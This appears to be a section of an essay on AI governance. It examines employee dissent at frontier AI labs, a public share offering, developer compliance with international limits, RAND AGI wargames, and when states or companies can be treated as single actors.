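A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's 2023 firing for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The case is good evidence about who held power in the company that week. People often describe it as a defeat of safety by profit, but it doesn't show that the staff would have resisted a board that stopped a dangerous model.

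#### What employees asked for in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. Fudenberg and Koh report that the statement had more than 1,300 signatories by late September.

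The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, so people who want a pause now and people who only want the option could both sign. That helps explain why the statement attracted so many people, but it also makes their signatures limited evidence of support for any particular agreement. Readers also can't tell from the total number of signatories what share of each company's staff agrees.

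Senior leaders signed too, so this was not simply workers opposing their bosses. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Among signatories commenting in a personal capacity, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. As with Sacks's dare to slow down alone, the fact that their companies keep racing does not prove these executives insincere.

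#### Dissent, and who is left after it

Other employees have gone further. In February 2026, several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, the journalist Maura Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. By October, Curi (2026) had described a revolt led by elite researchers in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that the systems in use internally were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected their leaders cared too much about winning to act on that concern. Researchers also disagreed. Some thought people would always be able to control AI, while others wanted to stop training any new models. Unhappy employees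 are more likely to talk to reporters, so the interviews show that the split exists but not how large it is.

Wiblin argues that staff have influence because companies fear losing talent. The threat to leave works best while nobody carries it out. If 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers want to slow down and 15 of them resign in protest, the share who want to slow down falls from 40% to 29%. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that when the people who care most about quality can easily leave, an organization loses those most likely to complain. Resignations can therefore make a company more united and easier to model as one actor, but also more inclined to race. They help safety only if the public warning does more good than the researchers would have done by staying and objecting.

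#### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A listed company's shareholders may know nothing about its mission and can sell within seconds of hearing about a delay. They can also sue if they think executives hid a risk to profits. Anthropic made such a suit harder to win by warning in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down.

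A public offering could either weaken or strengthen staff support for a pause. An engineer with $3 million in shares loses $300,000 if a pause lowers the price by 10%, and sees the loss the same day. Once she has sold her shares, she loses nothing when the price falls, and she can afford to resign. Companies often forbid employees to sell for some months after an offering, so it is likely to weaken support before it strengthens it.

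Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks later the same month, so having public shareholders did not rule out a short delay. This was an easy test because the delay was short and investors were still enthusiastic when it was announced. A long pause after a bad quarter, with a rival gaining customers, would be a harder test.

### When a government cannot answer for its developers

An international limit on AI development would bind states, but companies would have to comply with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how a state could show rivals that it will not use powerful AI against them, acknowledges that in the United States companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build such AI. The paper still focuses on the government, partly because the government can buy what the companies make. The government has already offered Anthropic, Google,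 OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million.

A government that buys from a company cannot necessarily stop it. In the earlier example of involuntary defection, state B gained 2 if state A delivered and lost 3 if A failed, so B would sign only if the chance of failure was below 40%. Suppose that A's government intends to comply, but delivery depends on five developers all keeping within the limit, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five comply is 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of failure, so B should refuse even though each company is very likely to comply. A law with inspections that raised each company's chance of complying to 95% would cut the chance of failure to 23%.

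Developers and their suppliers also have interests abroad that differ from their government's. Nvidia spent much of 2025 seeking permission to sell chips to China, and in December Trump agreed to let it sell H200 chips there in return for 25% of the revenue. The export order on Fable 5 hurt Anthropic's foreign business, and Asia Society thinks it may have led other countries to look at Chinese open-source models that no American agency can switch off. Many researchers at American laboratories are not Americans. One of them, an Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that as a foreign national he saw an American-backed effort as existential.

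Companies can also supply what governments lack. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also developed a filter for dangerous questions, and other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. Any US-China agreement on testing would need this kind of help, so developers would have a say in its terms.

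Rivals may not see these divisions. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that governments tend to believe other states are more centralized and coordinated than they are. According to Asia Society, close cooperation between Washington and the leading laboratories can strengthen Beijing's belief that the laboratories are part of the American security state. Chinese officials who believe this might think the White House had ordered an attack by a runaway American model. Treating the United States and its laboratories as one actor could therefore start a crisis, and an incident channel is one of the few tools that could correct the mistake in time.

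### What crisis games show about mixed play

Wargames can confront real people with such divisions. Girven reports that RAND has run 52 exercises based on nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part in two-hour sessions totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Players acted as senior American officials advising the president, with a mock national security adviser as chair. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

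The players did not behave like one actor. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more worried about the technology itself were ready to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' positions depended largely on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage and on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a lasting advantage favored aggressive measures that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

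The players had the same facts and the same national interest, so their differences came from their beliefs about the technology. This fits poorly with Allison's third model, in which officials' jobs explain much of what they argue for, and it suggests that better evidence about the risks could unite a government. The players also had to judge technical claims by China and by the company without a quick way to check them. This was another case of the expertise-authority gap, and they concluded that the government needed its own capacity to check such claims, as well as a framework for working with private developers.

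The design limits what these runs can show about how states and companies interact. The Chinese program and the company's request were scripted, so neither could respond to what the players recommended. Nobody had to win a vote, meet a payroll or live with the result. Other wargames assign the two governments and their developers to separate players, so a company can disrupt its own government's plan, but the organizers' assumptions about the technology strongly influence who wins.

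### What the models of 2026 leave out

Several recent modelling papers acknowledge this gap. Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among their model's limitations. They treat nations as rational actors, but note that an American governing party is also competing to keep power in a four-year election cycle, which can lead it to harm the country's long-term interests.

Suppose a pause harms a country by 3 units before an election and benefits it by 5 afterward, for a net gain of 2. A president who has an even chance of re-election, and counts only what happens while in office, expects 2.5 from the later benefit and therefore a net loss of 0.5. The payoff table for the two states may then favor a pause by both, while both leaders prefer to race.

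Gan takes each nation's payoffs as given and does not solve for what domestic laboratories and governments would do together. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms and suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. That is a large step, because a state has no equivalent to profit, which a firm's owners can at least agree on as a measure.

Models that ignore divisions within a state or company don't always overestimate cooperation. Such divisions can end a pause, but they can also cause one, for example when worried staff refuse to work on a project their company would otherwise have pursued.

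### When one actor is a good enough description

Treating a state or company as one actor works well when one person or body makes the decision. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, so a promise to keep that decision in human hands depends very little on the views of officials in the Treasury or California. The model also works when all factions rank the available options in the same order. Officials who disagree bitterly about a pause may all prefer having an incident channel to having none, so the model still holds for that choice.

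Another advantage of a simple model is that it is easy to tell when it is wrong. Trump's speech to the UN allowed a rough test, and the model passed without information about any individual official. A more detailed account is worth the extra work only if it predicts better.

The following questions help to tell which case applies.

| Question | One actor will do | Look inside |
|---|---|---|
| Who can say yes? | One person or body | Several that can each say no, or nobody clearly |
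| How do the factions rank the options on offer? | Alike | Differently, especially if some prefer both extremes to the compromise |
| Who has to do the work? | People the decider can command | Companies, staff or states that can refuse or leave |
| How long must the promise last? | Until before the next change of leadership | Through several |
| Do officials describe the agreement in the same way? | Yes | No, or one official gives two versions |
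| What happened to the last such promise? | It survived a change of people | It lapsed when they left |

For a five-year pause on training, nearly every answer from the American side falls in the last column. Treating each state as one actor was enough to explain why Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel, but whether anyone acts on the first alert will depend on the offices that receive it.
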